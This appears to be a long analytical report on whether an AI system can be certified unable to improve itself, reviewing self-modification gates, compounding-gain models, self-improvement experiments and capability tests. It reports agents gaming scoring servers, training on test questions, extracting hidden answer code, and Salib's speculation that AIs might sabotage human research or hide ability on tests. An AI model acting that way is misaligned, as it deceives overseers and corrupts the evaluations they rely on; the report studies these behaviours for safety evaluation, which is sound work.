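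Checking the most difficult safety properties of a single finite system is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that computers can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps only in an enormous amount of time. A fast method for checking these properties would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 rules out even a slow method for checking such properties across all finite systems at once. These are worst-case results, and a system that engineers designed to be easy to check may be far from the worst case.

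Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that modify themselves. He applies Rice's theorem again to show that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide in advance, for every system, whether it will remain safe after its next change. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the lack of an algorithm that works for all systems doesn't mean that no changing system can be certified. If an agent switches every day between two versions, and an inspector has proved both safe, the inspector can certify the agent permanently even though it never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita partly accepts this point when he says that his theorem may not apply to a system restricted to a small, fixed set of changes. Even if the conclusion were right, it wouldn't rule out certifying a system that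 doesn't change, which is what many claims of absence describe.

His result about testing is more troublesome. For any method that examines a finite number of inputs at each stage and approves a system that handles them all correctly, he constructs a series of systems that pass every time. Each system contains a list of the test inputs and misbehaves on all others. Passing a finite set of tests therefore can't guarantee good behavior on other inputs, although the result doesn't show that real systems behave this way.

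### Gates on self-modification

A developer could also let a system propose changes to its own weights and have a gate accept or reject each one. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets two conditions for such a gate over an endless series of proposals. The probabilities of its accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, and the probabilities of its accepting a safe change must add up to infinity, so that the system can keep improving.

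One kind of gate is a classifier, which predicts from a change's measurable features whether the change is safe. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so an unsafe change can have any features that a safe one can. A stricter classifier then rejects more of both. Suppose its rate of false acceptances on the nth proposal falls in proportion to 1/nᵖ, with p greater than 1, so that the rates add up to a finite total. Its rate of accepting safe changes then falls fast enough to have a finite total too, so the classifier can't keep the total for unsafe changes finite while letting the total for safe changes grow without limit.

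To show the size of the effect, Scrivens models the features of safe and unsafe changes as two bell curves one standard deviation apart. He allows one expected false acceptance over a million proposals. The best possible classifier then accepts about 0.0087% of safe changes, or 87 in total. The alternative, which he calls a verifier, accepts about 500,000.

The verifier starts from weights already found to be safe and accepts only changes too small to make them unsafe. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested this on a neural network with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. On 100 test routes, the robot always stayed at least 0.326 units from the obstacles. Scrivens estimated that the robot's path shifts by at most 44.57 times the distance the weights move. If that estimate is right, a change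 smaller than 0.326 / 44.57, or about 0.0073, can't cause a collision on those routes.

All 18 classifiers Scrivens tried on this network failed, including some that had sorted their training examples perfectly. The tests lasted only a few hundred steps, so they couldn't directly show what happens to a total over endless steps. But most of the classifiers kept accepting unsafe changes, and one soon rejected everything. The verifier accepted no unsafe changes in networks of up to 17,408 weights, where he could prove a bound instead of estimating it.

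The comparison overstates the verifier's success because it counts accepted changes without measuring how much they achieve. The verifier worked well on the robot's network only when the changes were about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. At the larger size, it would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes.

The distinction between the two kinds of gate is also less sharp than Scrivens suggests. The verifier is an accept-or-reject rule based on one feature, the distance from the safe weights. No unsafe changes exist within the distance it accepts, so the overlap assumption fails and the theorem does not apply. A classifier that used the same feature could do equally well, because the advantage comes from having proved a region safe.

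The evidence is weaker for language models. Scrivens tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, while training about 1.26 million added weights. He had no proven bound at this size, so he used an estimate with a fivefold safety margin. The distance check accepted 158 of 200 training steps, and the other 42 passed a test with ten hostile prompts. When he repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 changes tested failed, and the final model did not meet the safety standard. In a separate experiment with a simulated arm, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks.

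A distance check could support a claim that a system cannot improve itself if someone could prove how much a model's score can rise for a given change in its weights. Keeping the weights within a fixed distance of their starting point would then limit the improvement from weight changes, as long as the starting point stayed the same. Scrivens moves it as training proceeds, and in the ten-prompt experiment the weights traveled 234 times as far as a single check allowed.

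### When gains compound

Small changes can still add up to a large improvement. Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a system's score by one unit, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. The total gain is 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on, which approaches 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1 and grows without limit if r is 1 or more. For example, the total approaches 2 when r = 0.5 and 10 when r = 0.9.

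| r | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | No limit |

The eventual total is hard to predict from the early rounds. After five rounds, noisy tests might not distinguish a loop with r = 0.9, which will level off, from one with r = 1.1, which will not. Small errors in r also matter when r is near 1. If r is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the eventual total doubles.

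In practice, r could change over time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) replaces r with the ratio χa/σ, and gains compound when this ratio is above 1. The term a is how strongly a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that effect that remains after testing, integration and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

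In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2 at the start, so the ratio is 0.75 and gains fade. As more of the AI's work survives the process, the ratio climbs slightly above 1, then falls because the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Gains can therefore compound for a while and then stop compounding without anyone intervening.

In the basic version of this model, more staff or computing speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so fast progress doesn't prove that gains are compounding. Companies whose individual ratios are below 1 can also have a combined ratio above 1. Suppose a gain of one unit at either of two companies leads to another 0.6 units there and, through published papers and staff who change jobs, 0.5 units at the other, for a total of 1.1 units in the next round. An inspector who certified each company separately would miss this. The model's main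 weakness is that nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly, so Burtsev chose values to illustrate different outcomes.

Burtsev notes that "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" derives a closely related threshold. Two of its nine authors wrote for METR (2026) that they wanted such models in order to forecast whether AI capabilities will grow faster.

Whether automation leads to explosive growth depends heavily on the work that AI can't do. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at only 13% of tasks automated. This assumes that more output from the automated tasks can make up for slow progress in the others. If tasks that only humans can do slow down everything else, growth trails off unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to compensate.

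Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask under what conditions capability would become infinite in a finite time. In the simplest case, capability I grows at a rate of aIᵖ. It becomes infinite in a finite time if p is greater than 1, but can't if p is 1 or less and a stays bounded. For example, if I starts at 1 and a is 0.1 per year, capability becomes infinite after ten years when p = 2, but grows only 2.7 times as large when p = 1. Real capability can't become infinite, so some physical limit would have to intervene first. Proving that p is 1 or less and a stays bounded would be only modest reassurance, because capability could still grow exponentially.

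Jafari and colleagues also propose limiting growth by capping electrical power, restricting computing and requiring a system to pass tests before it continues. This suggests that a developer could more easily certify that a system's improvement loop is bounded than prove that the system has no such loop.

Suppose the coding agent's first round of improvement adds two percentage points. If r never exceeds 0.5, the total gain stays below four points, within the claim's five-point limit. If r is 0.9, the total could approach 20 points. Limiting the number of rounds also bounds the total, even if each gain can be larger than the last. With a first gain of half a point, five rounds and r no higher than 1.1, the total is at most about three points.

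The developer would need evidence about the first gain and r, and a reliable way to stop the loop after the last permitted round. A new training method could raise r, so the certificate should lapse whenever the developer changes how the system learns.

### Salib's argument about motives

Salib argues that an AI system would be wary of building a more capable successor because it would face the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system the goals its maker intends. He thinks the problem would be about as hard for the system as it is for people.

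An AI system could train its successor on its own written objective, but AI systems often learn goals that only resemble their objective. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. A system's learned goals are scattered across its weights, where neither people nor the system can easily read them.

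Whether a system would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to recognize the danger of doing so and to align a successor. Salib considers all six orders and expects recognition of the danger to come first and alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He also thinks AI systems might cooperate to prevent further improvement, perhaps by sabotaging human research.

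Salib concedes some of the objections. A system that had solved alignment would have no reason to avoid improving itself, and people could use narrow tools that have no conception of their own goals to improve AI. He also regards faster hardware as a relatively low-risk way for a system to improve itself. This last objection is stronger for scaffold edits, because an agent that saves a note or writes a tool keeps the same weights and so has little reason to expect the improved version to pursue different goals. A system might also accept some risk of a misaligned successor if it expected to achieve more of its goals overall.

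An argument about motives couldn't certify inability even if it were correct, because it assumes that the system can improve itself. On Salib's account, the restraint would end once the system learned to align its successors, so the most capable systems might be the least restrained. A system with a reason not to improve itself might also do badly on a test of self-improvement, and the testers could mistake its reluctance for inability.

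## Experiments in which AI systems improved themselves

Researchers have built AI systems that improved themselves, or improved another model, by each of the five routes that an inspector must rule out before concluding that a system cannot improve itself. Most of the gains were on narrow tasks, and people built the improvement loops and chose how to measure progress. The experiments still show an inspector which routes to check, how few resources they need, and how easily a rising score can mislead.

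### How a score can rise without self-improvement

Suppose the coding agent, which fixes 40% of bugs, edits its scaffold so that it tries to fix each bug three times and keeps whichever fix passes the tests. If the attempts are independent and the tests are reliable, it now fixes 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the bugs. The edit nearly doubles the score but also triples the computing. Testers could separate the two effects by giving the original agent three attempts as well. If the edited agent still does better with the same amount of computing, the edit has made it better at using that computing.

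Choosing the best of many versions also raises scores. Suppose the agent produces 80 edited versions of itself, none better than the original, and testers try each on 60 bugs. The standard error of each score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or 6.3 percentage points, so the highest of the 80 scores will typically be about 55%, which is 15 points above the original's true rate of 40%. This apparent gain disappears when the testers give the winner new bugs. One safeguard, which Lu analyzes, is to compare the old and new versions on fresh tasks each time, with an allowance for differences between the test and real use.

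*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared several automated methods of designing scaffolds for a small language model, using one year's questions from a math competition to choose a scaffold and the next year's to test it. The accuracy of every automatically chosen scaffold fell by more than 10% on the second year's questions. A simple scaffold designed by people, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5% and beat them all. The winning scaffolds also scored lower when they were rerun on the original questions, so luck had helped select them.

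The claim that the coding agent does not improve itself already includes two other controls: held-out tasks that the agent never encounters while trying to improve, and a frozen evaluator that it cannot edit.

None of these controls shows whether the improvement is recursive. To find out, testers have to compare how well the old and new versions make improvements. They can give both versions the same starting agent and the same budget, and see which produces the better result. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as recursive only if what it retains from earlier improvements makes its next revision better, and if it uses those gains to help improve its own method of revision. The paper reviews experiments with robots and finds several in which a robot's learning procedure improved, but none that isolated a recursive gain.

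### Agents that edit their own scaffolds

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round had four steps:

1. A control program picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
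2. A language model usually read the log of one task the agent had failed and proposed a general improvement.
3. The agent edited its own code to make that improvement.
4. The control program tested the new version and archived it if it could still edit code.

The weights of the underlying models never changed, and the agents could not edit the tests or the rules for choosing which version to modify.

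After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. On the full set of Polyglot, a collection of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had learned to edit individual lines instead of rewriting whole files. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation.

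Zhang and colleagues ran two other versions for comparison. When the original agent made all the edits, so that better agents never modified themselves, the best SWE-bench score was 39%. When the control program kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, the best score was 23%. They concluded that both self-editing and the archive were essential.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined the published logs and gave a different account of what caused the gain. The control program had chosen at random which failures prompted edits, so those failures could be compared with the agent's other failures. Across 145 edits, an edit fixed the failure that prompted it 8.3% of the time and other failures 11.6% of the time. Seeing a particular failure apparently did not help the system fix it, although an edit can be useful without fixing the failure that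 prompted it.

A typical edit fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. He then simulated the experiment with edits that sometimes helped and sometimes did harm, but had no effect on average. Keeping the better versions was enough to reproduce the result. The median best score in the simulations was 51%, close to the actual 50%. The middle 90% of simulated scores ran from 37% to 65%, and from 31% to 59% in simulations where the original agent made all the edits. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between the actual scores of 50% and 39%, each from a single run, is weak evidence that self-editing produced better agents.

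On this account, performance did rise, but selection could have produced the entire rise, and people had written the selection program. Self-editing had one clear advantage in the SWE-bench runs, where 49% of attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the original agent did the editing. The gap widened to 55% against 23% in the second half of the runs. But He found no sign that better agents made better edits. A higher share of working agents can speed up the search, but this speedup is limited because the share cannot exceed 100%.

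*Hyperagents* reports a more direct test of improvers, the code that modifies agents. The team took agents that had developed on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, and had them build programs to grade solutions to olympiad math problems. Each agent's improver stayed fixed while it produced new graders for 50 rounds. In five repetitions, the original improver achieved a median gain of zero on held-out problems, while the transferred agents' improvers achieved 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Transferring only the improver gave a gain of 0.62, and transferring only the task-solving code gave 0.10. The useful changes to the improver included a memory of what earlier rounds had tried and a record of which changes had raised the score.

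This is the best evidence of the recursive part of self-improvement in these experiments, but the number is inflated. The original grader scored zero because it did not put its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The transferred improvers also had little lasting advantage. After *Hyperagents* let agents edit their improvers for 200 rounds, those that started with the transferred improvers reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

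An inspector who tested the original improver for 50 rounds, without allowing edits to it, would have concluded that it could not build a better grader. The same starting system reached 0.61 when it had more time and could edit the improver. The inspector's conclusion would have been true only for 50 rounds with a fixed improver.

Scaffold editing is also coming to require less computing. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, identified repeatedly testing new versions as the step that uses the most resources. In their system, a language model compares pairs of proposed edits, and only the most promising versions go through the full tests. The system outperformed earlier ones of its kind on Polyglot while using less processor time and less money. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the agent edits itself by comparing several versions' attempts at the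 same task, instead of drawing on a single failure. An agent previously found unable to improve itself could therefore succeed with better search methods like these.

### Tools and memory

An agent can also improve without changing the code that runs it, by saving things it can use later. Voyager, a 2023 system from Nvidia and several universities, used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. When it wrote a program that completed a task, such as making a pickaxe, it saved the program in a library and called it in later tasks. GPT-4's weights stayed fixed. When Voyager ran without the library, its progress tended to level off in the later stages.

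More recent agents build tools for general computer work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. An inspector who examined the tools before and after a task might therefore miss any that existed only during it.

In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent modifies itself before it sees the tasks it will be tested on. Each new version learns from records of how the previous one inspected code, diagnosed failures and checked its changes. The agents used these records to build reusable tools and fix faults in how they called existing ones. The largest gains for individual agents were 11.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 5.0 points on SWE-bench, but a typical agent probably gained less.

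The search in *SelfSearch* uses no reward from those tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, the repeated test scores may have produced most of the improvement, which suggests that an operator could stop such a system from improving itself by withholding them. Withholding scores would not be enough to stop an agent that improves through practice at modifying code.

Saved tools and notes are easy to remove, so an inspector could test the agent, delete everything it has saved, and test it again on new tasks with the same amount of computing power. A large drop in performance would show that the saved material had improved the agent. No drop would suggest that the material didn't help with those tasks, although it might help with others.

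### Training data and weights

In Self-Adapting Language Models, a 2025 project at MIT, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write its own training data. It read a passage and wrote notes on what followed from it. The researchers trained the model briefly on these notes, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 39.7% after training on both the passage and the notes.

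The researchers then rewarded the model for notes that led to better answers. After two rounds of this training, it scored 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it scored with notes from GPT-4.1, a stronger model. The gain from 39.7% to 47.0% came largely from the model's better training data, so the model had become better at improving itself. But people supplied the passages and questions and designed the training method. When the model studied several passages in sequence, it also became worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

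A model can even write the problems it learns from. In Absolute Zero, another 2025 project, a model invented small programming puzzles, such as predicting what a program would print, and tried to solve them. A computer ran the programs to check the answers, and the model's weights were updated based on the results. A 7-billion-weight model trained this way gained about ten points on average across coding and math tests, without any outside training problems. The feedback still came from outside the model, because it could not change what a program did when it ran. The model had also learned from human writing before the experiment.

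Comparing an agent's old and new weight files would reveal changes like these, but it would not show that the agent had written training data for a successor. The agent's operator might not use that data until months later, on different machines.

Improvements can also move from one route to another. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which a system extends its scaffold, collects examples of what the extension makes possible, trains on those examples, and removes the extension. The scaffold returns to its previous size, but the model keeps the skill. An inspector who compared only the first and last scaffolds could conclude that the system had not improved.

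### Research on successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score them. It keeps the better programs and has the models improve them again. AlphaEvolve sped up part of the code used to train Gemini by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models therefore helped shorten the training of their successors, though by the calculation used for the compiler change, a 1% saving is worth less than two days of a normal year's progress.

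Gideoni and colleagues studied how much of such a gain comes from the AI system. They gave ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, and two much simpler methods a budget of $20 for each of nine math problems. The first method, which asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best one, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which asked for new programs based on a random selection of earlier ones that had run successfully, matched or beat it on six.

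How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search. On one problem, where lower values were better, AlphaEvolve and three other methods improved the best known result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, the three methods they could rerun all reached 0.3482, a further improvement roughly 20 times as large. Attributing the whole improvement to the search system would have given it credit for the researchers' work.

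*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes the claim that these simple methods are competitive. It reports that they did worse than AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in all three domains it tested. But its own method is also simple and leaves the model's weights fixed, and it outperformed methods that changed the weights during the search. Either way, an inspector can't assume that this kind of research requires elaborate software, because a model, a scoring program and enough repeated calls may suffice.

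Anthropic's experiment with automated safety research gave AI agents much more freedom. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People would face a similar problem in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. For example, if the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

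Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They recovered 97% after five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked more hours than the researchers, who would have put in 112 hours at eight hours a day, and they could invent new methods rather than only adjust existing ones. The experiment still shows how much research a company can buy for $22 per agent-hour when a computer can score the results.

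The 97% also came from a test on which the agents could check their scores as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the agents' computers, but agents could submit predictions to a separate server and receive a score. Some worked out individual answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting the set and checking whether the score rose. Others trained models from many random starting points and kept those that scored highest by chance. The team had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

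The agents' best method also worked beyond the original test, recovering 94% of the gap on a new set of math problems and 47% on coding problems. Their second-best method worked on math but made the coding results worse. The team then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. They suspect that a better way of drawing out the model's judgments might have worked.

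The original experiment improved small models from another developer, so only the test on Sonnet 4 could have shown Claude improving a Claude model. In a later experiment that came closer to showing this, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct problems such as deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The early version had not yet gone through most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap between the early version and a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version.

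Sonnet 5 was not allowed to train the stronger model to copy its own good behavior, and another AI system read each proposed method before Sonnet 5 ran it. In the wider project, the best methods also worked on safety tests the agents had never seen. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. The experiment measured safety rather than research ability, so it does not show that the successor became a better researcher. But it does show that Claude models can usefully train other Claude models, which an inspector might have wrongly ruled out after the failure on Sonnet 4 that came soon before.

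### Where self-improvement stalled

Many attempts at self-improvement have failed or stopped early, most often when the system had to judge its own work. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an influential 2023 finding that language models largely failed to correct mistakes in their reasoning when they reread their answers without outside feedback, and sometimes made the answers worse. Newer systems nearly always rely on external feedback, such as the result of running a program or looking up a fact. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision did help, but it mainly made the text more fluent and its terms more consistent, and did less to make it faithful to the original.

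A model can also damage instructions that already work. In a separate experiment, He gave a small model three lines of instructions for answering reasoning questions. The model then rewrote the instructions after seeing one of its mistakes and the correct answer. Its score fell by an average of 19 points, and only four of 27 rewritten versions did better than the original. About half of the loss came from answers that were cut off or in the wrong format. When He added deliberate errors to the instructions beforehand, the rewritten versions gained 5.4 points on average, because the model now had something specific to fix.

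Gains often level off after a few rounds. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that systems that improve themselves typically plateau quickly, and cite an early system for revising answers that stopped improving after a few iterations. Luo and colleagues report that data a robot collects on its own often brings modest gains that soon level off or even reverse.

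Training on a model's own output can cause a more serious failure called model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. The model then writes 1,000 documents, and its successor learns only from those. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the successor never learns the fact and can't pass it on. Over several generations, more and more rare material disappears this way, and common material takes its place.

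An outside check can add information in every round, so collapse does not always prevent self-improvement. In Absolute Zero, running programs gave the model information it did not already have. A good test suite does the same for a coding agent, so the failures of models to correct themselves without outside help are weak evidence that such an agent cannot improve itself.

The availability of outside checks helps explain where self-improvement has worked. Tan and colleagues counted 55 published improvement loops in 22 fields. In 53 of them, the system could check its results by running tests, using a simulation or reproducing a known result. Eight fields had no loop, and models already had considerable knowledge of economics, history and several other fields that lack such checks. These counts reflect only successes so far, and a reliable automatic judge for one of the other fields could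 quickly make self-improvement work there.

### What freezing the weights leaves open

Freezing an agent's weights closes only one route. The other four remain open, and each needs a different check:

| Route | What changes while the agent's weights stay fixed | How an inspector could look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold edits | The agent's code and instructions | Compare every version, including temporary ones, and test the old and new versions at equal cost |
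| Tools and memory | Saved programs and notes | Delete them and test the agent again |
| Training data | Records that another model can learn from | Trace where the records go, and train a model with and without them |
| Research on successors | Training methods, or the code that runs them | Find out which later models use the results |

Inspectors may have to compare more than the agent itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, a system that improves its strategy for exploring possible solutions while leaving the underlying coding agent unchanged. An inspector who compared the agent's code and weights before and after would find them identical, even though the system as a whole had become better at finding solutions.

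A frozen model can also benefit from improvements that a different model made. Zhang and colleagues took a scaffold that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that was not used in the search. The newer model solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. Testing it only with the original scaffold would not have revealed this jump, so a claim that a system cannot improve itself should lapse when an operator combines the model with a scaffold that inspectors have not tested it with.

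## Capability tests and what failure on them shows

A system that lacks a skill needed for self-improvement can't improve itself, even with write access to all of its own files. Unlike an argument based on access restrictions, this argument still holds if someone copies the model to another machine. It assumes that improvement by a given route requires a certain skill and that the system lacks that skill.

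He's simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine showed that selection can raise a score even when the edits don't help on average. An agent could therefore fail every test of research skill and still improve its scaffold, as long as some of its edits run and something scores them. Building a better successor without human help takes much more, including the ability to choose experiments, debug training code and notice when a result is wrong. Failure on research tests is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can't build a better successor than that it can't improve its scaffold.

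Nobody can test all of that work directly, since training a frontier model takes months and an enormous amount of computing. Testers use shorter tasks and reason that a model that can't do a small piece of research can't do the whole. This inference is unreliable because models don't find tasks hard in the same order as people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failure on one such task is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail on another.

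### How research tests work

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, set the pattern for many later tests. It consists of seven small research problems in machine learning, each run on a computer with high-end AI chips. In one, the agent has to make a language-model training script run faster without changing what it does. In another, the agent repairs a model whose input layer the designers have scrambled. In a third, the agent predicts the best settings for a large training run using only small experiments.

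A program scores each solution on a scale where the starting code gets 0 and a strong solution by the designers gets 1. For running times, the scale is logarithmic. If the starting script took 60 minutes and the designers' version took 15, a 30-minute version would score log(60/30) / log(60/15), or 0.5.

For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts at the same problems, with eight hours for each. The best agents of the time, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained less from extra time. Because the ranking depended on the time budget, a claim of inability needs to state the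 budget used.

Anthropic gives every new Claude model a similar problem. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

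Anthropic warns that this multiple is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains commercial models, and AlphaEvolve's work on such code saved only 1% of Gemini's training time. But every Claude model started from the same code, so the comparison between models is fair. In May 2025, a tester could have truthfully reported that the model was no better than a skilled person at this task, but that finding was badly out of date eleven months later.

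PostTrainBench, which researchers in Tübingen, Germany, released in December 2025, comes closer to the work of building a successor. Post-training turns a raw model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The agent gets a small raw model, one AI chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark. It finds or writes the training data, chooses a method and runs the training itself.

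In results from March 2026, the models trained by the best agent averaged 23%, while the original developers' post-trained versions averaged 51%. Part of this gap reflects resources, because the agents had one chip and ten hours and the developers had far more. But the agents could concentrate on one skill, while the developers wanted general assistants. One agent trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

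An AI system can fall short of human experts and still improve a model, so comparing it with them doesn't settle a claim that it cannot improve itself. The best agent on PostTrainBench made the raw models better, even though its versions scored 28 points below the developers' versions. To test the claim in the coding agent's table, an inspector would compare the trained model with the raw one and ignore the developers' version.

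### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so METR converts them into a length of time. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the agent itself usually works for much less time.

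The method needs tasks that the best models fail, and METR has been running out of them. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, describes even the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost all of it. The estimate then depends on a few hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

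An argument that a system lacks the ability to improve itself has to use the upper end of that interval. The test could not rule out that Opus 4.6 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a working week, or about 40 hours.

Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's latest results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate,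 it grows about tenfold in a year.

According to the full title of METR's update, these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is cost. If three people each did 30 week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 90 weeks of skilled work, and some attempts would fail. Testers therefore often estimate the human times for the longest tasks instead of measuring them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 40 hours could then really be 17 or 92.

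Multiplying task length by the same factor can also increase difficulty by different amounts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a forecast of when a model will reach a given task length can be wrong even if the trend has been steady.

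Cheating also makes test scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts. Counting them as failures is reasonable for most purposes, since counting them as successes overstates what the model did. But it is not reasonable when the test is meant to show that a model lacks an ability, because a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to solve it honestly. A cautious tester would report the score both ways and rely on the higher one.

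### Failures on work that needs judgment

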